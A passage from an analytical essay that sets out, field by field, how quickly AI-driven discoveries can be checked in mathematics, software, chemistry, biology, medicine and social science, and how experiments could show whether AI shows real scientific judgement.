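| Mathematics: a computation or proof, from seconds to months | Discoveries need a machine score or check during the search | AI also finds proofs and useful theories without one |
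| Software: running the program, from seconds to weeks | Faster programs and more security flaws found, but little progress in overall design | Better designs too, once developers train for them |
| Chemistry: making and measuring a compound, from hours to weeks | AI succeeds mainly through thousands of automated tests | AI's candidates succeed more often than experts', even in small batches |
| Biology: cells and animals, from days to years | Gains come from stored data and quick cell tests | AI also chooses slow animal experiments better than experts do |
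| Medicine: trials in patients, over years | More drugs enter trials, but the same share succeed | A larger share succeed in patients |
| Social science: surveys and field trials, from days to decades | Faster analysis, but AI's proposed policies do no better than experts' | AI's proposals do better in randomised trials |

Some recent results fit both explanations. An old problem in mathematics is to find the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and every point is within a set number of steps of every other. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records in a public table of these networks from the start of 2026 to 7 October, affecting 80 of its 126 entries. AI systems arrived at the same time, but the table's history is incomplete and does not prove that they caused the rise. A computer can check each network exactly, so we would expect rapid progress here under either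 explanation.

Isomorphic Labs had 17 molecules still in development, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. Comparing that number with OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results is uninformative, because even an excellent drug designer would have to wait years for trial results.

Chemistry experiments could give a clearer answer within a year or two. A laboratory could compare the success rates of candidates proposed by AI and by experts, without telling the people running the tests which were which. Repeating this on problems with no good simulation would test judgement rather than access to a better proxy. Researchers could run the same comparison in cell biology almost as quickly.

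Judging AI drug design will take much longer. Researchers would need second-phase trial results from nearly 50 drugs to distinguish a true success rate of 60% from one of 40%, and Jayatunga and colleagues had results from only ten. A single success or failure from Isomorphic would therefore reveal little about AI drug design in general, however important it was for patients.

In social science, how long a test takes depends heavily on the question. A government can test different wordings of a tax reminder on thousands of people and know within months which one led more of them to pay. Learning how a new preschool programme affected children's earnings as adults would take more than 20 years, and by then schools and the job market might have changed too much for the result to apply.
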